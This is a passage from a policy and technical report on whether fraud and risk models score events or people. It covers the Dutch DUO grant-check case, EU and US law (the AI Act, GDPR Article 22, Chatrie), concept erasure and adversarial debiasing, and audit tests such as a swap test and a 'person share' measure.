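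Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, later tried to find the disparity without using any data on origin. Their software searched for clusters of similar students whom the profile treated differently. In one cluster, containing 16% of the students analysed, half were high-risk, compared with 3% in the most favoured cluster. They estimate that 41% of students in the first cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% in the second. The software can only identify a group that gets more flags, so somebody still has to work out what its members have in common.

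### Was distance a proxy?

Distance could predict misuse without being a proxy for a personal trait. A student who secretly lives at home needs another address to register at, and the home of an aunt who lives nearby is a convenient choice. DUO had also checked random samples of students, 387 in 2014 and 293 in 2017, which show how common misuse was among students the profile had not selected. In these samples Algorithm Audit found a link between misuse and some distances, but no consistent link with age or type of education.

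That evidence is weak. Inspectors found misuse in 3.6% of the first sample and 3.8% of the second, or about 14 and 11 students. The link with distance appeared in 2014 but not in 2017. Still, type of education looks much like the coast road, since it correlates strongly with migration background and nobody has shown that it predicts misuse by itself. Distance is probably closer to a mixture, predicting misuse partly by itself and partly through its correlation with migration background. Researchers would need a far larger random sample, with each student's origin recorded, to separate the two effects.

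The formula for omitted traits describes a model that learns its weights from data, whereas DUO's officials set theirs by hand. According to the compliance service DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense". If that experience came mostly from cases involving students from migrant families, the officials moved the weight of a trait onto a feature, as a model does when the trait is omitted.

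Some of the evidence supports DUO. Its process found misuse about ten times as often as random checks did. Algorithm Audit's figures for 2014 also imply that inspectors reported misuse in about 60% of visits to students of non-European background and about 17% of visits to other students. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the visits critics object to were better justified than the rest. But the 60% depends on what the inspectors accepted as proof. *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, an article on Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, calls the evidence "sometimes extremely weak" and reports that DUO lost a quarter of the court cases. Algorithm Audit concludes that the data cannot show whether students of migrant background misused the grant more often.

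In 2024 the education minister nevertheless told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, and apologised on behalf of the whole cabinet. The data protection authority concluded that the criteria lacked an objective justification, which made DUO's use of personal data unlawful, the Dutch magazine Computable reported. In October 2024 a court in Overijssel refused to let DUO use evidence from a home visit because the selection had been discriminatory, according to the ministry's letter *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*.

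The government has since repaid the fines and the grants it had reclaimed, and in 2026 it accepted liability for the damage. Cursor reports that the government will offer 2,000 euros to each of about 10,000 students who lost money, and 500 euros to each of about 12,000 who were visited by inspectors but faced no consequences. It has set aside 80 million euros, half of it for running the scheme. Students who did cheat will also receive compensation, because DUO obtained the evidence against them unlawfully.

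Under the test for indirect discrimination, the disadvantage was enough to require DUO to justify its criteria, which it could not do. The officials and judges therefore did not need to decide whether distance was a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. The government used the same reasoning about type of education in an answer to the Tweede Kamer. Although the Dutch Equal Treatment Act does not protect people from distinctions based on education, the link between type of education and misuse was too weak to justify using it.

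### Which results the law covers

For the police, the closest rule in EU law is Article 11(3) of the directive on police data, which prohibits profiling only if it results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion. Because the rule concerns the result, a police force cannot defend a system by pointing out that ethnic origin was not an input.

The rule covers only profiling, so it may not apply to a route model that directs officers mostly toward one ethnic group. The list of sensitive data also omits nationality, sex and age. General equality law covers some of what the rule misses, and the Dutch appeal court's reasoning in the Moelander case could also apply to an event score.

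Under the test for indirect discrimination, the customs service in the example would have to justify using the coast road as a feature. Catching smugglers is a legitimate aim, but a feature with no effect of its own is hard to call necessary when the service could weigh the lorries instead. A feature like the weighbridge reading would easily pass the test, even if it flagged more foreign drivers than domestic ones.

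In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which judge a practice by its results. An order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue under laws that recognise disparate impact, such as the one on employment. But Prince and Schwarcz had already listed traditional disparate-impact liability among the ineffective remedies for proxy discrimination. A company can often defend a practice by showing that it predicts what the company wants to know, and a good proxy does that. Disparate treatment is also hard to show, because the plaintiff has to prove intent and a developer whose model found a proxy by itself usually had none.

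### Amnesty International's call for a ban

Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. The ban would cover hand-written rules as well as machine learning, and would apply even when a human makes the final decision. Amnesty points to systems in Denmark's benefit fraud investigations, French residence permits and Australian debt recovery, as well as the Dutch cases. It had already gone further than the Dutch government on DUO in *Profiled without protection* (2024), which argued that the checks discriminated by race and also by socio-economic status.

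Amnesty International's full report, *Automating Suspicion* (2026), argues that proxies can enter a system through the outcome it learns to predict as well as through its features. Nobody can observe crime or fraud directly, so developers use something they can count, such as new arrests in place of new offences, or honest mistakes on a benefit form in place of fraud. Event scores have the same problem. A customs model, for example, learns from what officers found, not from what the lorries carried. If officers searched one group more, removing every feature that correlates with the group would reduce the bias against it, but the record of finds would still be skewed.

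Amnesty's broader claims are harder to accept. It calls risk profiling tools consistently inaccurate, but DUO's process found far more misuse than random checks did, even if some of the findings were unsound. It also argues that nobody can design a neutral risk profiling algorithm because data about people are never objective. That is a fair criticism of arrest records, but it applies much less to weighbridge readings.

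Whether the proposed ban would cover event scores depends on how officers use them. Amnesty defines risk profiling as assessing how likely individuals or groups are to break a rule, and objects to decisions based mainly on group probabilities instead of behaviour that concretely indicates an offence. That objection would apply to an officer who stops a driver because the coast road has a high score, even though the software processed no data about the driver. It would not apply to opening a lorry because it weighs two tonnes more than its papers say.

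## Can personal information be taken out of an event-scoring model?

When the customs service in the coast road example removed nationality from its model, part of the weight the model had given to nationality shifted to the road. Developers have stronger methods than deleting a column, but most of them target a trait such as sex or ethnic origin and still let the model use the individual customer's or driver's record.

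### Deleting trait fields and identifiers

A model can still infer a personal trait from other data after the trait's own field is deleted. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) used American census survey data on income to test this. They withheld a person's sex, age or race from a model, then probed its embeddings for the missing trait. The probe reached an average AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.783 for a probe on the raw data. The embeddings had kept most of the information about the trait contained in the other columns, so deleting the field probably offers little protection, though it also reduces accuracy only slightly.

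Deleting identifiers, such as card and account numbers, from a model's inputs prevents anyone from looking a person up there by number alone. In *ID2Pattern*, a study from Ant International, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead replaced every identifier with a description of how it recurs in one user's record. Suppose Ben made the first four of his last five payments from device X and the fifth from device Y. The model receives 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, with a note that the device used for the fifth payment is new and a count of how often each device has appeared.

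This improved fraud detection. On more than 100 million payment sequences, the model beat strong competing models by 4.13%, and it did equally well when every identifier was new to it. The method also helps privacy because the model cannot memorise a particular card. But the record still describes Ben's habits, as it does when a bank replaces account numbers with random codes. It includes the shops and amounts, so a probe for age or sex should do about as well as before.

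### Cutting or pooling the history

Removing the history is the one method that guarantees a pass on the strict swap test, and it is expensive.

When Han and colleagues removed the payment histories from Ant's model, the share of all fraud found in the highest-scoring 0.5% of payments fell from 10.08% to 1.79%. If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent and the bank blocks the 5,000 with the highest scores, the model with histories stops about 101 frauds and blocks about 49 honest payments for each one. Without histories, it stops about 18 and blocks about 280 honest payments for each. The reduced model still had engineered statistics and links between users, so a strictly event-only model could do worse.

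Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, ran a similar comparison on 16,140 payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, 813 of them fraudulent. They asked three language models to judge each payment, first on its own and then with the user's recent payments, from which they had removed personally identifiable information.

| Model | Payments blocked without history | Payments blocked with history | Change in share of fraud caught | Change in precision |
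|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.3% | 8.6% | +6.8 points | +6.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.7% | 5.1% | +5.6 points | +17.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2% | 6.0% | +26.6 points | +7.1 points |

The Opus row shows most clearly how history helps customers. With history, Opus blocked about 740 fewer payments and caught about 45 more frauds, so it wrongly blocked about 785 fewer honest payments, or about 5% of all honest payments in the test. The gain for Sonnet is harder to interpret because Sonnet also blocked almost three times as many payments.

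These results fit older ones. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) reports that adding statistics about past transactions to a standard model had raised the detection of fraudulent transactions by 28%. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives an example of why. Two purchases made far apart at almost the same time are suspicious, even though each is ordinary by itself.

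A bank could keep a short payment history instead of none. An hour of payments is enough to count rapid attempts on a stolen card, and it presumably reveals much less about a person's life than two years of payments. Tan and colleagues found that even a limited window improves accuracy, but they didn't measure how much it reveals about personal traits.

The bank could also compromise by pooling, which means comparing a payment with the habits of a group. If it pools all its customers, the late transfer to a new payee scores 0.7% whether it comes from Ada's account or Ben's. Ada's honest transfers then look more than three times as suspicious as they should, and a thief's transfer from Ben's account scores 0.7% instead of 8%. Smaller pools would be more accurate, but to compare Ada with other night workers, the bank first has to classify her as one, which is profiling. Pooling payments by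 shop or route avoids this because the bank doesn't have to classify the customer.

### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict a trait from the main model's embedding. The developer trains the main model to do its task and also to make the adversary fail. If the training works, that adversary cannot predict the trait, but another network still might.

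Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how much this matters. They trained models on tweets until the adversary did no better than chance, which was 50%. Then they trained a new probe on the finished embeddings, using the same design as the adversary and the same data.

| Task | Trait | Fresh probe, ordinary training | Fresh probe, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
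|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a tweet | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The fresh probe recovered race, sex and age every time. For race in the sentiment task, it did even better, at 59.7%, on tweets left out of the adversarial training. Using five adversaries at once lowered its score for race in that task to 54.8%, but no variant removed all the traits completely. The race labels came from a model that relied partly on dialect, which makes race unusually easy to recover from text, but this does not affect the results for sex and age.

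Adversarial training has improved since then. At their strongest setting, Kenfack and colleagues reduced the AUC of a newly trained probe on unseen people from 0.746 to 0.542, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Across 120 tasks, their models narrowed the gaps between groups by 32–75% compared with the best ordinary model, while accuracy fell by 2–11%. Some of that loss may come from their deliberate use of a small model. A bank would also have to give the model examples labelled with the trait it wants removed.

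### Erasing a trait from an embedding

Concept erasure edits the embedding after training. The standard linear method, *LEACE* (2023), has a mathematical guarantee. It makes the smallest change to the embedding E that gives E the same average in both groups of a yes-or-no trait A:

mean(E | A = 1) = mean(E | A = 0).

No linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers from the embedding, can then do better than a constant guess. But two groups with equal averages can still differ in obvious ways. Suppose that after erasure one number in the embedding is 4 for every man, 2 for half of the women and 6 for the other half. Both groups average 4, yet a probe that checks whether the number is 4 identifies everyone's sex correctly.

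The guarantee also covers only the data that the developer used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe must score 0.5 on those data, so a company that reports this result has shown nothing about new customers. They also found that a trait can stay detectable among people with the same outcome. After LEACE, a probe could still tell which patients had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This second gap should be small in fraud detection because nearly all payments are honest, so equal averages overall mean nearly equal averages among honest customers.

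Newer methods are designed to work against nonlinear probes too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that the best earlier methods left a probe's accuracy 12–14 points above chance on embeddings tuned for a task. Their own method brought it down to chance but reduced task accuracy, and the loss was larger when the sample was skewed. A laundering model whose confirmed cases come mostly from one nationality would probably have the same problem.

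Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the accuracy lost by erasing personal information. They erased gender from embeddings of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession from a list of 28. When gender could be predicted with only about 56% accuracy, which is roughly chance for these data, they still predicted 74% of professions correctly, compared with 56% using the method of Akbari and colleagues, or 61% when that method could also use the profession labels.

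Simai and colleagues prove that their method can remove a trait completely, but only under ideal conditions, one of which is that the other information in the embedding is independent of the trait. Payment data is unlikely to meet this condition, because a purchase at a shop that sells mainly to women reflects both spending and sex. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much other information can be kept when a trait is completely erased. Simai and colleagues also warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

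These experiments used text and images. If the developer of a payment model erases sex from the embedding but still gives the scoring layer the raw list of shops, that layer can infer sex from the list.

### Limiting the model to pre-set criteria

A short list of criteria gives the strongest guarantee against hidden information, because an inspector can read everything the score depends on. The EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning when it barred self-learning systems from screening air passengers. Readable criteria can still disadvantage one group, as the three used in the Dutch student grant profile did.

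Fixed criteria also become outdated as criminals adapt. Tan and colleagues found that periodically retraining a standard fraud model, rather than leaving it unchanged, raised both its precision and the share of fraud it caught by about four percentage points. The unchanged model was not a list of readable criteria, so the comparison shows only the effect of not retraining. During a coordinated attack, the unchanged model missed most of the fraud, and their best system caught 42 percentage points more.

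That system adds short, readable rules to a language model. Each week, software proposes rules that combine an amount with one or two other conditions, and a fixed program accepts only those that past outcomes support. With almost the same number of payments blocked, the rules raised the share of fraud caught by 7.3 points and precision by 5.4 points. But the rules change without a person's approval, the feature of self-learning systems that the Court objected to, and the underlying language model still takes the user's history as input. A bank could fix the first problem by having a person approve each week's rules.

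### Blind to ethnicity, dependent on the account

Suppose a bank erases sex, age, religion and ethnic origin perfectly. Ben's late transfer can still score 8% and Ada's 0.2%, because the model still reads their histories. The two goals have different definitions:

- The score is blind to a trait if its distribution is the same in every group: P(s | A = a) does not depend on a.
- The score is blind to the person if the history never matters: s(e, h) = s(e, h′) for every event e and any two histories h and h′.

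Neither implies the other. The coast road model, for example, is blind to the person, but its average scores still differ by nationality.

| Method | Blind to the trait? | Blind to the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete trait fields | No, other fields carry the trait | No |
| Delete identifiers | No | No |
| Remove all history | No, a place or time can be a proxy | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Often nearly, with no guarantee | No |
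| Concept erasure | Against linear probes on the fitting data; against all probes only under ideal conditions | No |
| Pre-set criteria | Only if no criterion is a proxy | Only if no criterion uses the history |

A bank could combine methods, for example by removing the history and then erasing sex from what remains. It would lose accuracy twice.

### An audit for someone with access

A regulator or internal auditor who can run the model could check whether it scores events or people with five tests:

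1. **Swap test.** Run the strict version on a sample of payments, scoring each one with the histories of many other customers.
2. **History removed.** Retrain the model without account histories and compare its accuracy and its flags with the original's. Blanking out the history in the original model is not enough, because that model never learned to work without it.
3. **Probes.** Train fresh probes for each trait on customers whose data nobody used to build or erase anything, with at least one nonlinear probe. Add an identity probe, which tries to match two embeddings of the same customer from different months.
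4. **Error rates by group.** Among honest customers, compare how often the system flags each group. Among real frauds, compare how often it catches them.
5. **Correlation with a person-level score.** Average each customer's event scores, train a separate model to rate customers directly, and see how closely the two rankings agree.

The swap test can produce a single number. Every swapped score varies for two reasons, the event and the person, and the auditor can measure how much of the variation comes from the person:

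person share = average over events of Var(score | event) / Var(score).

The person share is 0 if only the event affects the score and 1 if only the person does. It makes sense to compute it on the logarithm of the odds, so that doubling the odds counts the same at any level. A late transfer scores 0.2% for Ada and 8% for Ben, while an ordinary transfer scores about 0.09% for both. If the auditor tests one late and one ordinary transfer with each person's history, the person share is about half. If the auditor instead weights the transfers by how often customers make them, with late transfers at 2%, the share falls to about a third.

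A model with a person share of zero would clearly count as event scoring. So would a model whose flags stay the same when the auditor replaces every history, if the bank keeps only the flags and discards the scores. Any cut-off above zero is arbitrary. Under a 40% limit, the same model would pass or fail depending on how the auditor weighted the transfers.

The other tests need more interpretation:

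| Test | Result expected from event scoring | Where a cut-off would be arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| History removed | Same flags and same accuracy | How many changed flags are too many |
| Probes for traits | No firm expectation, since shops and places reveal traits too | How far above guessing is too far |
| Identity probe | Poor matches, because the embedding describes one payment | One match in 500 is chance, but one in 50 is not obviously a profile |
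| Error rates by group | No firm expectation, since an event feature can be a proxy | How large a gap is acceptable |
| Correlation with a person-level score | Weak, but not necessarily zero | The strength that makes a set of scores a ranking |

The error rates measure discrimination and don't show whether a score describes an event or a person. They are still useful, because a bank's overall rate can hide a large gap between groups. *FairGBM* (2022) uses data from a large European bank's checks on new account applications. These checks may wrongly block at most 5% of honest applicants. Suppose a tenth of honest applicants are older, and the bank blocks 14% of them but only 4% of the younger ones. The overall rate is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%, so the bank meets its limit. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) compares groups by dividing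 one group's rate by the other's, which gives 3.5 here.

The correlation also depends on the length of the record. An average of three payments is mostly noise, so the same model could show a weak correlation after a month and a strong one after two years. Ada's and Ben's averages showed that a model without histories can also rank customers, so the correlation is best read as a measure of how easily the bank could turn its event scores into a list of suspicious people.

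### Sensitive data for bias tests

An auditor needs to know customers' traits to train trait probes or compare groups. Banks seldom record ethnic origin or religion, and Article 9 of the GDPR restricts collecting them, so the data needed to test for some of the most serious kinds of discrimination are the hardest to get.

Since 27 July 2026 the AI Act has had a new Article 4a, which creates an exceptional legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another law firm, DLA Piper, explains that providers of high-risk systems may use it only as far as strictly necessary and must meet several safeguards at once. One is that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively. The article replaces an earlier rule in Article 10(5), and *Rewriting the rules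 of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the new legal basis as extended.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 4a is one of two exceptions to the principle that the AI Act leaves data protection law unchanged. The exception applies to the directive on police data as well as the GDPR, so it could help to audit a police system that scores routes. The position of banks is less certain because the Act does not class financial fraud detection as high-risk. A bank would have to show that the extended part of Article 4a covers its model, or rely on another GDPR exception.

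When the Commission proposed the change, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act workable but raised concerns about the use of sensitive data, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards. These concerns are reasonable, since a bank that collects its customers' religion to check for bias then has a record of it.

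The safeguard about other data may push auditors towards the method that Algorithm Audit used for the Dutch student grants, in which the national statistics office supplied only group totals. Auditors can use totals to compare how often a system flags each group, but not to train a probe, because that requires knowing the trait of each person whose embedding the probe reads.

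## Where else could the law draw the line?

Auditors can measure how far a score depends on a person, but lawmakers still have to decide what legal consequences the result should have. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act draws the line at whether a system profiles somebody. Other rules and proposals base protection on the purpose a developer declares, the effect of a score on a person, the amount of data an authority links, or the moment when the police obtain records. Lawmakers could also use an auditor's measurement to draw the line, and some campaigners want a ban that covers places as well as people.

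An invented case shows how much these lines differ. Emil opens a bank account to collect money for a football supporters' coach trip. Over two months, dozens of people he barely knows send him small sums, and he passes the money on to the coach company within hours. The bank's monitoring system scores his next transfer, of 900 euros, as 8% likely to be money laundering, and software freezes the account that evening. The next morning, an employee looks at the alert for two minutes and files a report with the financial intelligence unit, which passes it to the police. If the scores are accurate, 92 of every 100 customers with such an alert have done nothing wrong.

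### The declared purpose

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems is based mainly on purpose. The developer states what a system is for, and under the European Commission's draft guidelines, it is classified before anybody has used it. Developers therefore know their duties in advance, and an inspector can check most of the developer's claim by reading the manual and the sales material. If classification depended on what a model had learned, it could change every time the developer retrained the model.

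Under the draft, a developer also cannot take a system off the high-risk list just by requiring a human to approve its output. The rule that a system split into parts counts as one system applies to AI agents that pass work to each other.

The weakness of this line is that a model's purpose reveals little about what the model has learned. One of the Commission's examples is a system that compares police case files to find crimes committed by the same offender. It uses suspects' physical traits, clothing, vehicles and socio-demographic indicators, and it forecasts further offences. The Commission leaves it off the high-risk list because the forecasts do not concern a particular individual. But if the system forecasts that a young man from a poor district will probably commit the next burglary, a detective may well link that forecast to a particular person.

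The rule on split systems applies when the developer configures the parts for a listed use, so developers can avoid it by leaving the last step to another organisation. Emil's bank bought its monitor to meet its own legal duties, and the police bought different software to analyse suspects. Nobody designed the two to work together, so nobody declared a purpose for the combination. Article 25 of the AI Act gives a user who uses a system for a high-risk purpose the provider's responsibilities. That would cover a police force that ran the bank's monitor on its own suspects, but probably not one that only receives the alerts.

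Under this line Emil has no protection from the monitor. He gains some only if police software later profiles him.

### The effect on a person

A lender in Germany refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

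Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes such a decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. Otherwise the lender would be unable to explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would owe people nothing under Article 22.

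This line suits event scores well. Article 22 covers automated processing in general, with profiling as just one kind, and a frozen account harms Emil equally whether the bank scored him or his transfer. The judges were ruling on a person's credit score, so applying the ruling to a transfer's score is an inference, but the gap they wanted to close exists in both cases.

An American example shows why a score's effect matters more than its label. Immigration officers use a tool called ELITE, which maps where potential deportees may live and gives each address a confidence score, as Laperruque describes. An officer testified that a lead from the tool had prompted a raid and that he did not know what data its recommendations were based on. The raid affected the people at the address, even though the score was for the address itself.

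The main objection is that "strongly" has no fixed meaning. According to the German court that referred the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the judges did not have to say whether refusal in 60% of cases would be enough. Small effects may also fall below the threshold. For example, a twenty-minute roadside stop might not be significant by itself, even for a driver who is stopped every month.

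The easiest way around the line is to employ a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software. A bank could tell its staff to overturn one alert in ten, which would look like independent judgement although the other nine would still depend on the score alone. An auditor could test for this by adding invented alerts about clearly innocent customers to the queue and counting how many the staff uphold.

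This line helps Emil the most so far, because software froze his account without human involvement. Article 22 allows exceptions, including for decisions authorised by EU or national law, but that law must provide safeguards. The report to the police is a harder case. The employee spent two minutes on it, and if she reports nearly every alert, she arguably draws strongly on the score. But a bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported him, which makes it almost impossible for him to contest the report.

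### The amount of linked data

The Dutch government's SyRI system searched for benefit and tax fraud by combining up to 17 categories of data about the residents of an area, including their work, debts, housing and education. An intermediary replaced names with codes, linked the records and ran them through a risk model. The intermediary then restored the identities of the people the model flagged, and government analysts decided who should be the subject of a risk report.

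In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so nobody could check it for bias or find out how their data had led to a report. The judges also held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if it has no legal consequence by itself. That reasoning would help Emil, whose report is at least as serious.

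Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out a more general rule in February 2023. Under a Hesse law, police were using a Palantir platform thousands of times a year to search across their databases, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. The Court held that automated analysis interferes with people's rights again, in addition to the original collection of the data, because it can produce new knowledge about them. How serious the interference is depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method. Looking up one name in one file is a mild interference, while letting self-learning software search for patterns in everything the police hold, including data about witnesses and victims, is a severe one. The police may interfere that severely only to avert a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. Both states had allowed almost any data and any method on much weaker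 grounds. The Court voided Hamburg's law and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

This line is attractive because it applies at the point where harmless records become revealing, as license plate readings do once they cover a year. It applies whether the final score describes the driver or the driver's next trip.

But nobody can say how much linking is too much. The judges in The Hague weighed SyRI's linking together with its secrecy, so a transparent version might have survived. Revolut's results on money laundering suggest that linking also makes some suspicions more accurate.

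A designer could avoid linking databases by having each agency train a model on its own records and pass on one score per person. A final program would combine the scores, and no one would hold a full file. The German rule would partly cover this because it depends on the methods used as well as the data. It would not cover a company that holds all the data itself, as Revolut does with its 24 billion events.

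Emil's bank also used only its own records, so neither judgment restricts the monitor. The German judgment becomes relevant when the police add the report to a platform like Hesse's. Even then its scope is limited, because it concerned laws on preventing crime, and different rules govern investigating a past offence.

### The search

American constitutional law applies earlier, when the police obtain the records. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a warrant to conduct a search in a criminal investigation. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that officers conduct a search when they obtain seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone used.

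The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned an investigation that began with no suspect. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached it. The police got a "geofence" warrant, which draws a boundary around a place and demands data about the phones inside it. The boundary was a circle with a radius of 150 metres, and the warrant set out three steps:

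1. Google supplied location data, without names, for every phone in the circle within half an hour of the robbery.
2. Officers shortened the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, both inside and outside the circle.
3. Officers shortened it again, and Google supplied names and phone numbers.

Google gave police three names, including Okello Chatrie's. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

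Like many event scores, this inquiry starts from a place and a time and ends with people. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that even a single visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private, and that the Fourth Amendment applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". The data from the second step had shown people's trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

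The vote was 6–3, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The justices left the appeal court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and that court has scheduled argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled against the warrant because no judge supervised the officers as they shortened the list. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) had argued that a warrant sufficiently limited in time and space is lawful, though Kerr found the second step unclear. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because American courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant.

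The best argument for requiring a warrant is that, if the process works as intended, a judge considers the request before the police know anybody's name, and it doesn't matter how a developer describes the software. In practice, the review can be cursory. TeachPrivacy (2026), a law professor's blog, cites a study in which reviewers eventually approved 98% of warrants and spent a median of three minutes on each.

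A more basic objection is that the line leaves out most of the records that event scores use. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records because they gave it the information voluntarily. Kagan declined to apply that rule but did not overturn it, and repeated the statement in *Carpenter* that there is "a world of difference" between phone locations and bank records. The difference is less clear in the experiments on personal traits, where payments revealed people's sex much better than a week of phone locations did. Locations reveal other things, but payments are not obviously less intimate. TeachPrivacy adds that banks were as indispensable to daily life as phones are.

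Before *Chatrie*, lower courts had applied the older rule to digital records. A federal appeal court had treated a customer's records at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as "directly analogous" to bank records, The Sentinel (2026) reports. Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon (2026). Protection for number-plate readings is also doubtful, because Kagan distinguished an earlier ruling that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements partly on the ground that phones also follow people indoors.

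Police can avoid the legal limits on demanding data by buying it instead. American agencies have bought phone locations from commercial brokers, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a purchase can be a search. Designers can also protect people by changing where their data is stored. Google moved location histories onto users' devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them, though many other apps still collect locations.

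Emil's bank scored its own records and sent in a report without any government search, so even an American judge sympathetic to *Chatrie* would have to set aside a fifty-year-old precedent to help him.

### Measured dependence on the person

Lawmakers could turn the audit into a legal test. A score would count as event-level only if its person share, the part of its variation that comes from whose event it is, stayed below a limit. Because the test applies to the model itself, a bank that had accidentally trained a model that profiles people would fail, however carefully it had written the manual.

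The objection to limiting the person share is that a model's dependence on a person can benefit him. Ben's payment history helps his bank notice a thief, while Emil's made him the suspect, yet the limit would treat both models alike. It would also give banks a reason to adopt models that ignore history, which block many more honest payments for each fraud they stop.

The number is also easy to manipulate. In the earlier test, with one late and one ordinary transfer, the person share was about half. Suppose the developer adds a third kind of event, transfers between a customer's own accounts, and the model scores these at 0.001% for everybody. On the log-odds scale used in that test, with every kind of event counted equally:

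| Events in the test | Variance due to the person | Total variance | Person share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late and ordinary transfers | 1.78 | 3.58 | 50% |
| The same, plus transfers between own accounts | 1.18 | 9.97 | 12% |

The easy events increase the total variance but not the part due to the person, so a model that failed a 40% limit now passes, although every late transfer has the same score as before. A regulator could publish a fixed list of test events, but developers could then tune their models to the list, as some carmakers did with emissions tests.

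Emil's alert would fail almost any version of the test because it depends nearly entirely on his account. The same 900 euros from an account with an ordinary history would score close to the base rate. This result applies only to the monitor and doesn't determine whether the bank may freeze his money because of the alert.

### A ban that includes places

In March 2022, while the AI Act was still a proposal, 38 civil-society organisations led by Fair Trials and EDRi asked legislators to ban predictive policing. Their letter objected to predictions about "individuals, groups and areas or locations", according to Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society*. The legislators adopted a much narrower ban, and in 2026 Amnesty International renewed the call for a wider one.

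The case for a ban is that it removes a boundary that police would otherwise cross without trying. If an officer stops Carl because his street is red on a map, the stop raises hard questions under Article 5(1)(d) that wouldn't arise if the map didn't exist. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Surveillance Studies Network made a related argument to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, that police data are biased because policing is biased, so adjusting the software cannot solve the problem.

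Not every signatory's reasons require a ban. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, whose company Eticas audits algorithms, gave reasons that support strict regulation. She wanted developers to prove that they had taken precautions, and she wanted authorities to offer redress.

Customs authorities have the strongest reply, because EU law obliges them to use event tools. The Union Customs Code requires checks other than random ones to be based primarily on electronic risk analysis. The European Commission's draft lists what this analysis looks for, including unsafe food, plant disease, counterfeit goods and illegal waste. Suppose officers can open 1,000 of 100,000 consignments, and one in 200 breaks the rules. Opening 1,000 at random would find about five breaches. If 1,000 consignments weigh more than their papers state, and this mismatch is ten times as common among consignments that break the rules as among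 those that don't, as in Dora's case, opening those 1,000 would find about 48.

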